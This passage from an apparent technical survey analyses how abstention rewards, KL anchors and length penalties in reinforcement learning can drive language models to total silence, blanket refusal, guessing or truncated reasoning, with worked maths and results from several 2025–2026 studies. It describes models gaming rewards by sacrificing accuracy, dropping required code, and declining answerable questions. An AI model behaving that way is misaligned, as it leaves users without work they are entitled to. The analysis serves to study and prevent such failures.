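The likelihood term has weight μ. The log probability of a full answer is the log probability of answering, log a, plus the log probability of the text given that the model answers. Only log a depends on v, and its slope is 1 − a. The term therefore pulls the score up with a strength of μ(1 − a), which approaches μ as the model goes silent. It doesn't fade, because the trainer supplies the answer and does not have to wait for the model to sample one. The two forces balance when

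μ(1 − a) = a(1 − a)m, so a = μ/m

In the earlier example with strong and weak prompts, answering lost an average of 1.475 points. With μ at 0.1, the answer probability settles at 0.1/1.475, or about 7%.

| Answer probability | Push from the reward | Pull from the likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | −0.156 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | −0.369 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | −0.133 | 0.090 |
| 0.068 | −0.093 | 0.093 |
| 0.01 | −0.015 | 0.099 |
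| 0.001 | −0.0015 | 0.100 |

The reward is stronger above 7% and the likelihood term is stronger below it, so the model returns to this level from either side. If μ were larger than m, the likelihood term would be stronger at every level and the model would answer every prompt. At the balance point, the mean reward is −m × μ/m = −μ. A mean reward that levels off at −0.1 instead of 0 during training would indicate that the likelihood term is keeping the model from going completely silent.

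Adding a likelihood loss prevents total silence but does not make the model selective. With a single shared score, the model answers 7% of the strong prompts and 7% of the weak ones. A larger μ only makes it answer more of both kinds. Holding the answer probability at 50% would require a μ of 0.74, and the model would lose 0.74 points per prompt.

The likelihood term keeps the model producing answers, so the reward can still teach it to tell prompts apart. At an answer probability of 7%, about 43% of groups of eight responses contain at least one answer, compared with 0.8% at a probability of 0.001. If the model learned to score the two kinds of prompt separately, the reward and the likelihood term would both push its answer probability on strong prompts towards 1. On weak prompts, where answering loses 3.4 points, the probability would settle at 0.1/3.4, or about 3%. Whether a model learns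 this depends on how well its internal signals separate the prompts, and the likelihood term does not improve that separation if its examples include both kinds equally.

Choosing examples only from prompts that the model answers well would help somewhat, because the likelihood term would then directly raise the score on those strong prompts. If the model could tell strong prompts from weak ones, training would keep pushing it to do so. The developer would first need to test the model to find the strong prompts. With one score shared by all prompts, the choice would not help the model separate them. In that case, if the strong prompts are half of the total and each keeps its weight of 0.1, the balance point falls to 3.4%, because the pull comes from only half as many prompts.

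Averaging the likelihood loss over an answer's tokens can weaken the safeguard without anyone noticing. In the calculation, μ is the weight on the decision to answer, which the first token may determine in practice. If the trainer takes the mean loss over a 200-token answer and multiplies it by 0.1, the first token has a weight of only 0.0005. The balance point is then 0.03% instead of 7%, so most groups of eight would again contain no answers. A developer can avoid this by weighting the first token separately, as Li and colleagues do with their control tokens.

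The 7% figure also applies only if the trainer uses the plain reward. Group normalisation changes the reward's gradient, which moves the balance point.

### KL(base, new) as a safeguard

A KL anchor in the opposite direction from the usual one has nearly the same effect as the likelihood term. KL(base, new) averages over responses from the starting model:

KL(base, new) = average over base responses of log[p_base(y | x) / p_new(y | x)]

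Because training can change only p_new, lowering this divergence is the same as likelihood training on responses that the starting model wrote. If the starting model answers with probability a₀, the anchor pushes the score up with strength β(a₀ − a), which approaches βa₀ as the model approaches silence.

With β at 0.05 and a₀ at 0.88, the answer probability in the worked example settles at about 3%, whereas under the usual anchor, KL(new, base), it would fall to about one in a trillion at the same strength. With β at 0.1, it settles at 5.9%. This is slightly below the 6.8% for a likelihood term of equal weight, because 12% of the starting model's responses are silent and the anchor used here preserves those too.

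Che and colleagues prove that KL(base, new), which they call the "reverse" KL, keeps the answer probability above a floor proportional to β. They also give a general test for whether a penalty can prevent collapse, based on the product of the answer probability a and the penalty's slope with respect to a. If this product goes to zero as a does, the penalty becomes too weak near silence to prevent collapse. Yan and colleagues' rate term and KL(new, base) both fail this test. KL(base, new) passes it, as does −log a, the part of the likelihood term that acts on the decision to answer.

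The direction of the KL term matters even more if silence is a new special token. Davidov and colleagues point out that KL(new, base) is undefined for a token that the starting model never emits. They therefore leave that token out and apply the anchor to the probabilities of the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. This keeps the text of the answers close to the starting model's, but the anchor no longer resists a rise in silence. KL(base, new) is defined even with the silence token included. The starting model always answers, so a₀ is 1 and the pull is β(1 − a), the same as that of a likelihood term with μ equal to β.

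Che and colleagues reran the simulations that had ended with zero coverage, replacing the usual anchor with a penalty on how far the weights move. This penalty also does not fade when the model outputs nothing, so the new runs suggest how much a lasting pull can achieve.

| Confidence signal | Coverage with the weight penalty | Best possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0% | 3.5% |
| Medium | 23.4% | 25.9% |
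| Strong | 46.8% | 46.9% |

In the medium and strong cases, the model learned nearly the right selection once something kept it from going completely silent. In the weak case, it still ended up answering nothing. These results come from a four-parameter model with a different penalty, so they support KL(base, new) only by analogy. But they agree with the calculation above that the reward and the confidence signal determine the selection under a safeguard of this kind.

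KL(base, new) penalises the new model for dropping any response that the starting model gave, including the wrong answers that an error penalty is meant to remove. In the worked example with β at 0.05, the model would keep answering 3% of the weak prompts along with 3% of the strong ones. A likelihood term on selected correct answers avoids part of this problem, because the developer chooses what the model should preserve.

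### Supervised training before the reward

A more familiar way to combine the two kinds of training is to run them one after the other. *Abstain-R1* (2026) first fine-tunes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so that this stage doesn't bias it towards either response, and then applies group-normalised training with a reward. The first stage ensures that the model can produce both answers and refusals, but its loss is absent from the second stage, so μ in the calculation above is zero there. The supervised examples therefore affect where the answer probability starts in the second stage but don't pull on it afterwards.

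*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information before they answer, shows that the starting point can still matter. Supervised training on examples of refusal left the models refusing only about 10% to 13% of the time, whatever share of the examples were refusals. The researchers then added unanswerable questions to the reinforcement learning data. Without a supervised stage, the model refused too often, with refusals rising to as much as 52.2%. After a supervised stage, it refused too rarely and kept answering even when questions had no answer.

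## Length penalties and empty answers

Most of the rewards described so far are the same for a correct answer whether it takes ten tokens or a thousand. Developers of reasoning models often also penalize length, because long reasoning costs money and keeps users waiting. A per-token penalty indirectly rewards silence, since an empty output receives the smallest penalty.

Let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0, and let every token cost c. An answer of n tokens with probability p of being correct earns p − cn on average. An empty output earns 0, or −c if the end-of-sequence token counts. Leaving that token aside, answering pays only when

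p > cn

The answer threshold therefore rises with the length of the answer. If the reward also includes an error penalty λ, the threshold becomes

(λ + cn) / (1 + λ)

In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty of 0.005 per token as a baseline for their method. They used a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuned to reason step by step through arithmetic word problems. On GSM8K, a standard set of these problems, the model got 53.9% right and wrote 78.4 tokens on average, so its expected reward was 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147. On GSM-Hard, which has more difficult numbers, it got 15.3% right and wrote 97.3 tokens on average, so its expected reward would be −0.33, lower than the 0 it would get for outputting nothing.

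Answering every problem earns more reward than outputting nothing as long as the length penalty per token is below accuracy divided by average answer length. That limit is 0.0069 on GSM8K and 0.0016 on GSM-Hard, so a penalty between the two would favor empty answers on GSM-Hard but not on GSM8K.

The length penalty also favours shorter forms of silence. If "I don't know" takes five tokens, the penalty reduces its reward by 0.025 relative to an empty output. Under group normalisation, a single empty output among seven such replies would score 2.65 however small that difference was. Even a very small penalty could therefore train the model to replace a readable refusal with a blank reply.

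### What the charge did to a small Llama

Xie and colleagues used this reward in group-normalised training with a KL anchor. The table compares the model before training and after 50 steps on four test sets. The rewards are calculated from the accuracies and lengths and exclude the anchor. The last column shows the rewards for the same answers if the length penalty applied only to correct ones.

| Test set | Accuracy | Tokens | Reward, all answers charged | Reward, correct answers charged |
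|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 29.4 | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 16.6 | 0.44 → 0.46 | 0.51 → 0.50 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 17.7 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.78 → 0.76 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 39.5 | −0.33 → −0.12 | 0.08 → 0.07 |

On GSM8K, the model's reward rose even though it lost a third of its correct answers. The length penalty was 0.005 per token, so losing one percentage point of accuracy lowered the average reward as much as adding two tokens. Accuracy fell by 18.3 points, equivalent to adding about 37 tokens, but the outputs became 49 tokens shorter on average.

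On the easier sets, SVAMP and MultiArith, rewards instead peaked at step 30, at 0.48 and 0.78, and then fell as the answers kept getting shorter. By step 50, the reward on MultiArith was lower than before training. This may be because shortening spreads between prompts through shared weights, as silence does, so that shortening answers to hard problems also cut reasoning that the easy ones needed. The results don't test this explanation.

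Even after training, the model earned less reward on GSM-Hard than an empty output would have. But GSM-Hard is outside the training distribution, so the model probably never received those lower rewards during training. It may also never have sampled an empty output, whereas shorter answers are easy to sample because response length varies between samples.

### Guessing is often cheaper than reasoning

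Besides staying silent, the model can save tokens by skipping the reasoning and guessing. Xie and colleagues trained another version of the same Llama to give its answer directly, and it got 21.2% right on GSM8K and 5.0% on GSM-Hard. If such an answer takes five tokens, its average reward is 0.187 on GSM8K and 0.025 on GSM-Hard. The first figure is higher than the 0.147 that the model earned with full reasoning, and the second is higher than the reward for silence. Under a length penalty alone, silence earns more than a five-token guess only if the guess has less than a 2.5% chance of being right.

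An error penalty changes this. With λ at 1 and no length penalty, the reasoning model would earn 0.078 per problem on GSM8K, slightly more than it would for silence. Adding the length penalty lowers this to −0.314, and the direct guess would earn −0.60, so silence now scores higher than both. The two penalties are more dangerous together than apart, because the length penalty discourages the reasoning that makes answers correct, and the error penalty then makes guessing without reasoning score worse than silence. Answering everything would lose points on average, which is the first condition for the collapse that Che and colleagues describe.

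### Charging only correct answers

A developer can apply the length charge only when the answer is correct:

reward = 1 − cn if correct, 0 otherwise

A wrong answer and an empty output now earn the same, so silence has no advantage over trying, as long as cn stays below 1. In the table, this reward falls on all four test sets as the answers get shorter, so it would not have favoured the change from the original model to the one at step 50. (The calculation assumes that correct answers are as long as the average one.)

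Penalizing length only in correct answers still gives the model an incentive to shorten them. Under this penalty, one more token of reasoning is worth writing if it raises the chance of being correct by more than cp/(1 − cn), whereas a penalty on every answer requires a gain of c. For the original Llama, with c = 0.005, the correct-only penalty requires a gain per token of 0.0015 on GSM-Hard, 0.0044 on GSM8K and 0.0062 on MultiArith. It therefore lowers the threshold most where the model is usually wrong, and can raise it slightly where the model is nearly always right.

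In their own method, Xie and colleagues apply a penalty of 0.01 per reasoning token only when the answer is correct. Reinforcement learning with this penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 46.5%, and the reasoning grew slightly, from 30.5 to 32.1 tokens. This isn't a clean comparison with the baseline, because their model can save tokens without giving up the reasoning by replacing stretches of it with compressed internal vectors.

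Under their formula, a correct answer with more than 100 reasoning tokens would earn less than 0, and therefore less than a wrong answer or an empty output. Ordinary written reasoning by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in their study averages 117 tokens on GSM-Hard, and a correct answer of that length would earn −0.17. A developer can avoid this by setting a minimum reward for correct answers.

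Length penalties applied only to correct responses can also make responses too short. When every response to an easy question is correct, their rewards differ only by length, and group normalisation can turn a difference of a few tokens into a score as large as one for correctness. The question then trains the model only to be brief.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different problem in groups with some wrong answers. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and have length penalties of 0.4 and 0.6, while the six wrong ones have no penalty. The average penalty over the group is 0.125, so both correct responses are treated as much too long. Before the trainer divides by the standard deviation, correctness gives each of them an advantage of 0.75, and the length term subtracts 0.275 from one and 0.475 from the other. If the trainer compared lengths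 only among correct responses, the shorter one would gain 0.1 and the longer one would lose 0.1.

Peng and colleagues make that comparison and also adjust the length penalty according to the share of answers in the group that are correct. They report using about 60% fewer tokens on GSM8K and over 20% fewer on AIME25, a set of difficult competition problems, with the same or better accuracy.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) also rewards brevity only on correct answers, with an adaptive method called ACOER. After 1,200 steps, its model solved 88.4% of MATH-500 problems with an average of 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the original. The savings were 78.6% at the lowest difficulty level and 52.6% at the highest. A comparison run collapsed to 55.2% accuracy but still wrote 1,119 tokens on average, so it had mainly lost accuracy rather than learned to output nothing.

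### Length collapse

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, call it *length collapse* when responses become drastically shorter during training while the reward keeps rising. They found it with a cosine reward, which adds a length term to both correct and wrong answers. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 ended up writing 9.1 tokens per response, compared with 697 after training on correctness alone. Average accuracy over five test sets fell from 15.9% to 9.5%.

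The one printed example, from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, consists only of a boxed final answer, which is correct. The model still answered but no longer showed its reasoning. The Llama results also suggest that the model kept answering. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The collapsed Llama got 25.8% right with 7.3 tokens per response. If it had left many questions blank, it would have scored below 25% unless its remaining answers were better than guesses. Because guessing keeps the GPQA score from falling further, the average over the five test sets understates the damage. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 28.8% to 10.0%.

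A similar check is possible for the 1-billion-parameter Llama trained with a per-token penalty. Its average response on GSM8K fell to 29.4 tokens. If it had kept writing 78-token answers to some problems and output nothing for the rest, it would have answered only 37.5% of them. To get 35.6% of all problems right, it would have needed to be right on 95% of those it attempted. General shortening is much more likely, although an average cannot rule out some empty outputs. These studies mostly report mean lengths, and a count of responses with no visible content would settle the question.

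Wang, Li and colleagues also describe a second failure, *training collapse*, which shows up in the reward, unlike length collapse. When they used a penalty that adapts to how often the model solves each problem, both the reward and the number of tokens fell sharply. Empty outputs would cause both declines, but so would short wrong answers.

The length reward of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

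length term = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

Correct answers always receive this term, but wrong answers receive it only when it is negative. If a group's responses run from 80 to 100 tokens, a correct 80-token answer gets a bonus of 0.5. If the group also includes an empty response, the shortest length becomes zero, and the same 80-token answer gets a penalty of 0.3 instead. A 100-token answer gets a penalty of 0.5 with or without the empty response.

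The empty output gets 0, which is better than any wrong answer of 80 to 100 tokens in that group. At full weight, the longest answer gets 0.5 if correct and −0.5 if wrong, so it needs a 50% chance of being correct to match silence, the same threshold as with an error penalty of 1. With the length term doubled, the longest answer gets 0 when correct, so silence is at least as good even for a model that is certain. A single empty output can thus cause full-length answers to receive a large length penalty. In the available results, this reward led to shorter answers rather than silence, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 97.5 tokens and 13.3% accuracy.

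Wang, Li and colleagues replace the token count with a conciseness score from a 3-billion-parameter model, and multiply it by correctness so that a short wrong answer gets no reward. With this reward, the Llama model wrote 425 tokens and got 16.4% right, slightly more than when trained on correctness alone. When they instead added the score regardless of correctness, in tests on Qwen2.5, the correctness reward on the validation set fell by 9.8%. This is fairly direct evidence for rewarding brevity only when the answer is right, although the score measures repetition and irrelevant steps as well as length.

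### Whether the penalty or the training is at fault

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that poor optimisation, not the penalty, causes the loss of accuracy. They give zero reward to any response longer than 4,000 tokens and charge nothing for length below that limit. With ordinary group-normalised training, their 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model became less accurate as it became shorter. They trace the damage to three problems:

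- Cutting responses off makes rewards noisier within each group, which distorts the normalised scores.
- The model's choices become too predictable, partly because training ignores updates to unlikely words such as "Wait" that begin a new line of reasoning.
- Early in training, nearly half of the prompts yield no reward in any of 16 attempts, mostly because every attempt is too long.

They normalised rewards over the whole batch, allowed larger updates to unlikely tokens, and dropped prompts on which all attempts earned the same reward. The 7-billion-parameter model then wrote 69% fewer tokens and was at least as accurate as before on all five test sets. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 77% fewer and improved on all five. Its accuracy on AIME-24, another competition set, rose from 29.8% to 34.4%.

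This is strong evidence that a model can reason much more briefly without becoming less accurate, but it doesn't show that a per-token penalty is safe. Below the 4,000-token limit, a long correct answer gets the same reward as a short one, and a wrong answer gets the same reward as an empty one. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, giving up accuracy on GSM8K increased the reward, and a better optimiser would maximise that reward more effectively. Poor optimisation more plausibly explains the result on MultiArith, where the model ended with less reward than it started with.

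Liu and colleagues also combined their training method with other length penalties, including a cosine one. Changing the penalty shifted the balance between accuracy and length, while their optimisation changes gave higher accuracy at a given length. Accuracy on AIME-24 still fell from 66.4% to 63.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained on public data. Merging part of the trained weights back into the original model restored the accuracy, but the reduction in tokens relative to the original shrank from 55% to 46%.

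Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, give a way to tell when shortening starts to do harm. They measure the correlation between length and correctness within each group of responses. It was negative at first, meaning that shorter responses were more often correct, so training could remove words without removing useful reasoning. The correlation moved towards zero as a length penalty took effect. A positive correlation would mean that longer responses tend to be correct more often. Empty outputs would push the correlation upwards because they are the shortest possible responses and are never correct.

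A Kimi-style length penalty shortened a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's responses from 8,809 tokens to 2,993 and lowered its accuracy from 68.4% to 60.3%. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster but reduced accuracy more for the same cut in length. Training on correctness alone had already cut the length to 5,689 tokens and raised accuracy to 69.5%.

Their own method gives extra reinforcement to the shortest correct response in each group instead of penalizing length, so an empty output can never receive that reinforcement. The method reached 71.3% with 4,716 tokens.

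### Raising the cost of length later

The break-even rule gives a reason to delay a length penalty. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, a 100-token answer scores worse on average than an empty one while the model is right less than half the time. If training first raises accuracy to 80%, the same answer gets an average reward of 0.3. A developer could therefore reward only correctness at first and add the penalty once answering clearly scores better than silence, or set the penalty separately for prompts of different difficulty.

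*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier method, ThinkPrune, that gradually lowers the token limit during training. After training with a 4,000-token limit, Liu and colleagues lowered the limit to 2,000 only for questions that the model answered correctly at least half the time. Over another 150 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's average length fell from 2,405 to 2,167 tokens. Accuracy changed little on four test sets but fell from 55.6% to 53.9% on AIME-24.

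Linking the penalty to success doesn't guarantee stable training, since the penalty in the collapse described above also depended on how often the model solved a problem. It is also unclear when the penalty should be strongest. Wang, Li and colleagues give conciseness the most weight at the start of training and let part of that weight decay, and removing the decay lowered the correctness reward by 3.9%. They could start early because wrong answers got no reward for being short. A length penalty on every answer is riskier at the start, when a weak model is more likely to get less reward for answering than for outputting nothing.

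### Shorter refusals

In an informal study from early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects of length penalties in Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and two other small models. They trained on mathematics with this reward:

reward = correctness × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here z is the response's length relative to other correct responses in the group, measured in standard deviations, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.4, a correct answer earned at least 0.6 however long it was. Wrong answers and empty outputs both earned 0, so an empty output had no advantage over a wrong answer.

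The researchers cut Qwen3's output to about 15% of its original length without a collapse and found no critically bad side effects. Accuracy on competition problems held up in a check with one attempt per problem. However, they struggled to shorten the reasoning further without damaging the model's abilities.

The models also changed how they refused requests outside mathematics. On 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception, all three gave fewer refusals with an explanation, and terse refusals rose by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points. The total refusal rate changed little. The training had penalised length only on correct mathematical answers, so the brevity had spread to refusals, which were never scored.

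Qwen3 also took more shortcuts. Asked to count spelling errors in a long text, it was right 84% of the time, down from 94%, and in half of the failures it had checked whole paragraphs instead of individual words. In a code-editing task, it often left out unchanged functions that it should have copied. It included functions that needed editing when the researchers moved them to the end of the file. A check for empty outputs would therefore not detect responses that leave out only part of what the user asked for.

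### Paying for speed

A reward for a quick response creates a similar incentive. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni to reason while a person is still speaking (*Learning When to Think While Listening in Large Audio-Language Models*). Every half second or so, the model either waits or writes a short thought. When the speaker finishes, it writes one last thought, then answers. The user has to wait for that last thought, so part of the reward favours a short one.

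Song and colleagues warn that rewarding speed alone can produce premature answers, empty thoughts or malformed output. They give this as a reason for their design but did not test it, since even their simplest version combines speed with correctness, valid format and the timing of thoughts. Rewarding only the final answer would cause the opposite problem, because the model could wait until the end and do all its reasoning while the user waits in silence.

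Their safeguard is a validity gate. A response that breaks the required format, for instance by leaving out the last thought or the answer, receives only its format score, which is zero or negative. Only a valid response can earn points for speed or correctness. With the full reward, the model's accuracy on synthetic speech was 70.3%, compared with 67.6% for the original, and the last thought shrank from 10.4 to 9.0 tokens. On 186 recordings of real people, the version with supervised training alone was the most accurate.

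The same gate could stop an empty text output from earning a bonus for brevity. If every answer carries a penalty, though, the gate would not be enough, because a valid response can then earn less than the zero given to an invalid one. With the 0.005 penalty on GSM-Hard, an empty output would have to lose at least 0.33 points for the original Llama to do better by answering. Even then, a model could satisfy a gate that checks only for visible text by writing a single meaningless character. A gate that requires a readable final answer prevents this, but it also needs to accept a recognised form of abstention if the developer wants the model to be able to decline.

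## What abstention rewards did to small models

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 gave abstention its own score in reinforcement learning, mostly in models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Many of the trained models kept answering and made far fewer mistakes, while a few declined nearly every question. Much of the difference comes from how the model's initial accuracy compared with the answer threshold set by the rewards.

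### One payoff for every question

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) awarded 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, equivalent to an error penalty of 1 and an answer threshold of 50%. They trained on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, using a group-normalised method with a KL anchor, and another language model graded the answers. The table shows results, calculated from the published scores, for CRAG questions with retrieved documents.

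| Model | Right | Wrong | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 47.0% → 48.9% | 45.1% → 21.5% | 7.9% → 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.1% → 38.1% | 45.4% → 16.2% | 9.5% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% | 12.6% → 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 7.7% → 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 56.2% → 58.2% | 27.1% → 18.2% | 16.7% → 23.6% |

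Every model made fewer errors, and all but the smaller Qwen also got more questions right. Some of that gain probably comes from better use of the documents, which partly hides the loss of correct answers from abstaining. A fairer comparison is with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on a reward of −1 for anything but a correct answer. That version almost never abstained and got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. Scoring abstention at 0 instead of −1 therefore reduced wrong answers by 20 percentage points and right answers by less than 4.

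The models lost more correct answers when they had to answer from memory. Without documents, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen answered a third of the CRAG questions and got 24.9% right, compared with 35.3% for the version that always answered. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, it answered 8.9% of the questions and got 3.6% right, compared with 13.2%.

There is some evidence that the trained Llama abstained selectively. It abstained on 84.5% of the questions that almost no method answered correctly, compared with 24.0% of the whole test set. It also kept answering arithmetic problems, which were not part of its training. On GSM8K, it declined 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before. R-Tuning, an older method that uses likelihood training, teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it fails, here those it got wrong in all 256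 attempts. After R-Tuning on CRAG, the same Llama declined 91.3% of the GSM8K problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

The reward worked only with a good grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the grading model with simple rules, Llama declined 96.4% of the questions and got none of the others right. They attribute this to poorer training signals, and the threshold may explain how those could cause silence. If the rules accepted only 60% of right answers because the rest were worded differently, the starting Llama's average reward would fall from a gain of 5 points per 100 questions to a loss of 34. Declining every question would then raise the reward substantially.

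### Raising and lowering the reward for silence

Wei and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama with rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for silence, which correspond to answer thresholds of 25% and 75%. The model was silent on 15.4% of the questions at −0.5, 24.0% at zero, and 33.7% at 0.5.

Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.1. With a reward of 0.5, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right, and only about 63% of the lost answers were right. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best value because it gave the largest difference between right and wrong answers, but that difference is what the zero-reward model was trained to maximise. If abstaining is worth 0.5, the model trained with that reward scores higher, with 51.6 points per 100 questions compared with 49.2.

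Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They trained IBM's Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion) on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Training ran for at most 500 steps on about 8,000 questions and changed only a small set of added weights.

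| Reward for silence | Answer threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / silent | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78% | 55.7 / 27 / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48 / 10.3 / 41% |

At a reward of −0.5 neither model ever abstained, which makes sense because a random guess among four options already has a 25% chance of being right. Granite's sudden change between −0.25 and 0 also fits the threshold. Before training, it got 46.8% right when it had to answer every question, so answering was worthwhile at −0.25, where the threshold is 37.5%, but not at 0, where it is 50%. Qwen got 67.5% right, just above the highest threshold in the table.

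When trained with an abstention reward of 0, Granite was still selective. It answered 21 of every 100 questions and got 15 of them right. With a reward of 0.3, it declined every question and so earned 0.30 points per question. The version trained at 0 would have earned about 0.32 under the same rule, so declining everything was probably not the best Granite could do. But the test set had only about 100 questions, far too few to confirm a difference of 0.02.

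#### When the model never tries silence

On MATH, a set of competition-style problems with open-ended answers, Granite declined to answer only 0.03% of the time before training, even though its prompt allowed it to. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for declining, it never declined. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration, because the model declined too rarely for the reward to reinforce it.

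They therefore taught the model to decline first, by fine-tuning it on data in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for declining, Granite got 35% of the MATH problems right, got 26% wrong and declined 39%. The version that never learned to decline got 66% right and 34% wrong, so teaching the model to decline avoided 8 points of errors but lost 31 points of right answers, though the two runs also used different rewards for declining. They present the result as a success because the starting model, when given the option to decline, got 54% wrong.

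Random labels give the model no reason to connect silence with difficulty. On the medical questions, with an abstention reward of 0, Granite trained this way declined to answer 73% of the time. It got 48% of its answers right, the same as before training when it had the option to decline. Reinforcement learning alone reached 71% while answering a similar share of questions. Each figure rests on only about two dozen answers, so the difference could be chance, but we would expect it if random labels taught the model to stay silent without teaching it which questions to skip.

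Using the questions that Granite had got wrong as the silent examples worked no better on MATH. Granite declined 44.4% of the problems when silence was worth −0.5, 81.2% at −0.25, and 96.1% at 0. The fine-tuning had apparently damaged its mathematics as well, since only about 27% of its answers were right even at −0.95, when it answered nearly everything. The rewards that made it mostly silent were again those whose threshold was above its accuracy.

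### Rewarding silence only where the label calls for it

A label-conditional payoff should make a model less likely to abstain when a question has an answer, because abstaining then earns no more than answering wrongly. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used such a payoff to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on TimeQA, a dataset of questions that depend on dates. Some of the questions have no answer. One asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, a period after her divorce.

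The models first learned from worked examples and then went through three passes of group-normalised training. "No Answer" earned 1 point on questions without an answer. On answerable questions, an answer could earn up to 2 points, with up to 1 for overlap with the reference and 1 for an exact match. Everything else earned 0, apart from a small bonus for the right format.

In the original data for the easier half of TimeQA, only 12.4% of the questions have no answer, and the trained model rarely declined to answer. When Zhou and colleagues raised that share to 50%, the model declined every question. The rewards explain both results if the model can't distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Their trained 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 0.58 for overlap and 0.43 for exact matches, so answering an answerable question earned about 1.01 points.

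| Questions without an answer | Always answering earns | Always declining earns |
|---|---|---|
| 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the balanced data, the two strategies earned almost the same reward even at the accuracy the model reached after successful training. Earlier in training, when its answers were presumably worse, declining would have earned more. Balancing the two kinds of question therefore made total silence more attractive, because declining is easier to get right than answering.

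Training on the original mixture also made the model abstain far less on other tasks. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model declined to answer 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions and 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning on the easier TimeQA questions, it declined only 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones.

#### Refusing when the documents lack the answer

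Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to answer from supplied documents, and to output the fixed phrase "NO-RES" when the documents did not contain the answer. The training questions came from BeerQA, which requires facts from several documents. Some examples had the right documents, some had irrelevant ones mixed in, and some had only irrelevant ones, in which case the correct response was NO-RES.

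Training used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which compares a response's reward with a learned prediction instead of a group mean. A correct response earned 3 points early in training, rising to 7, and an incorrect one lost the same amount. Declining an answerable question was therefore penalised as heavily as a wrong answer. Other reward terms encouraged the required format and good writing, and training included a KL anchor.

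Their full method adds a relevance reward. A ranking model scores how relevant the language model's written reasoning and each document are to the question. The reward is the reasoning's score minus the highest document score, so it is positive only if the reasoning scores higher than every document. This should encourage the language model to combine information from several documents. The table averages the results over four sets of questions.

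| | Before training | PPO | PPO with relevance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence: correct refusals | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Evidence supplied: right answers | 43% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| Evidence supplied: wrong refusals | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| Irrelevant documents added: right answers | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |
| Irrelevant documents added: wrong refusals | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |

With labels alone and no relevance reward, the model learned to refuse when it should, but it also refused more than a third of the questions it had the evidence to answer.

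One reason is that refusing can have the higher expected reward even when the evidence is probably there. Under label-conditional payoffs, as calculated earlier, refusing is better once the chance that the evidence is missing exceeds p/(1 + p), where p is the chance of answering an answerable question correctly. The starting model got 59.6% of the BeerQA questions right when it had the evidence, which puts the threshold at 37%. If the three kinds of training example were equally common, the chance that the evidence was missing was already 33% before the model had read anything, so a little doubt would be enough to make refusal the better choice.

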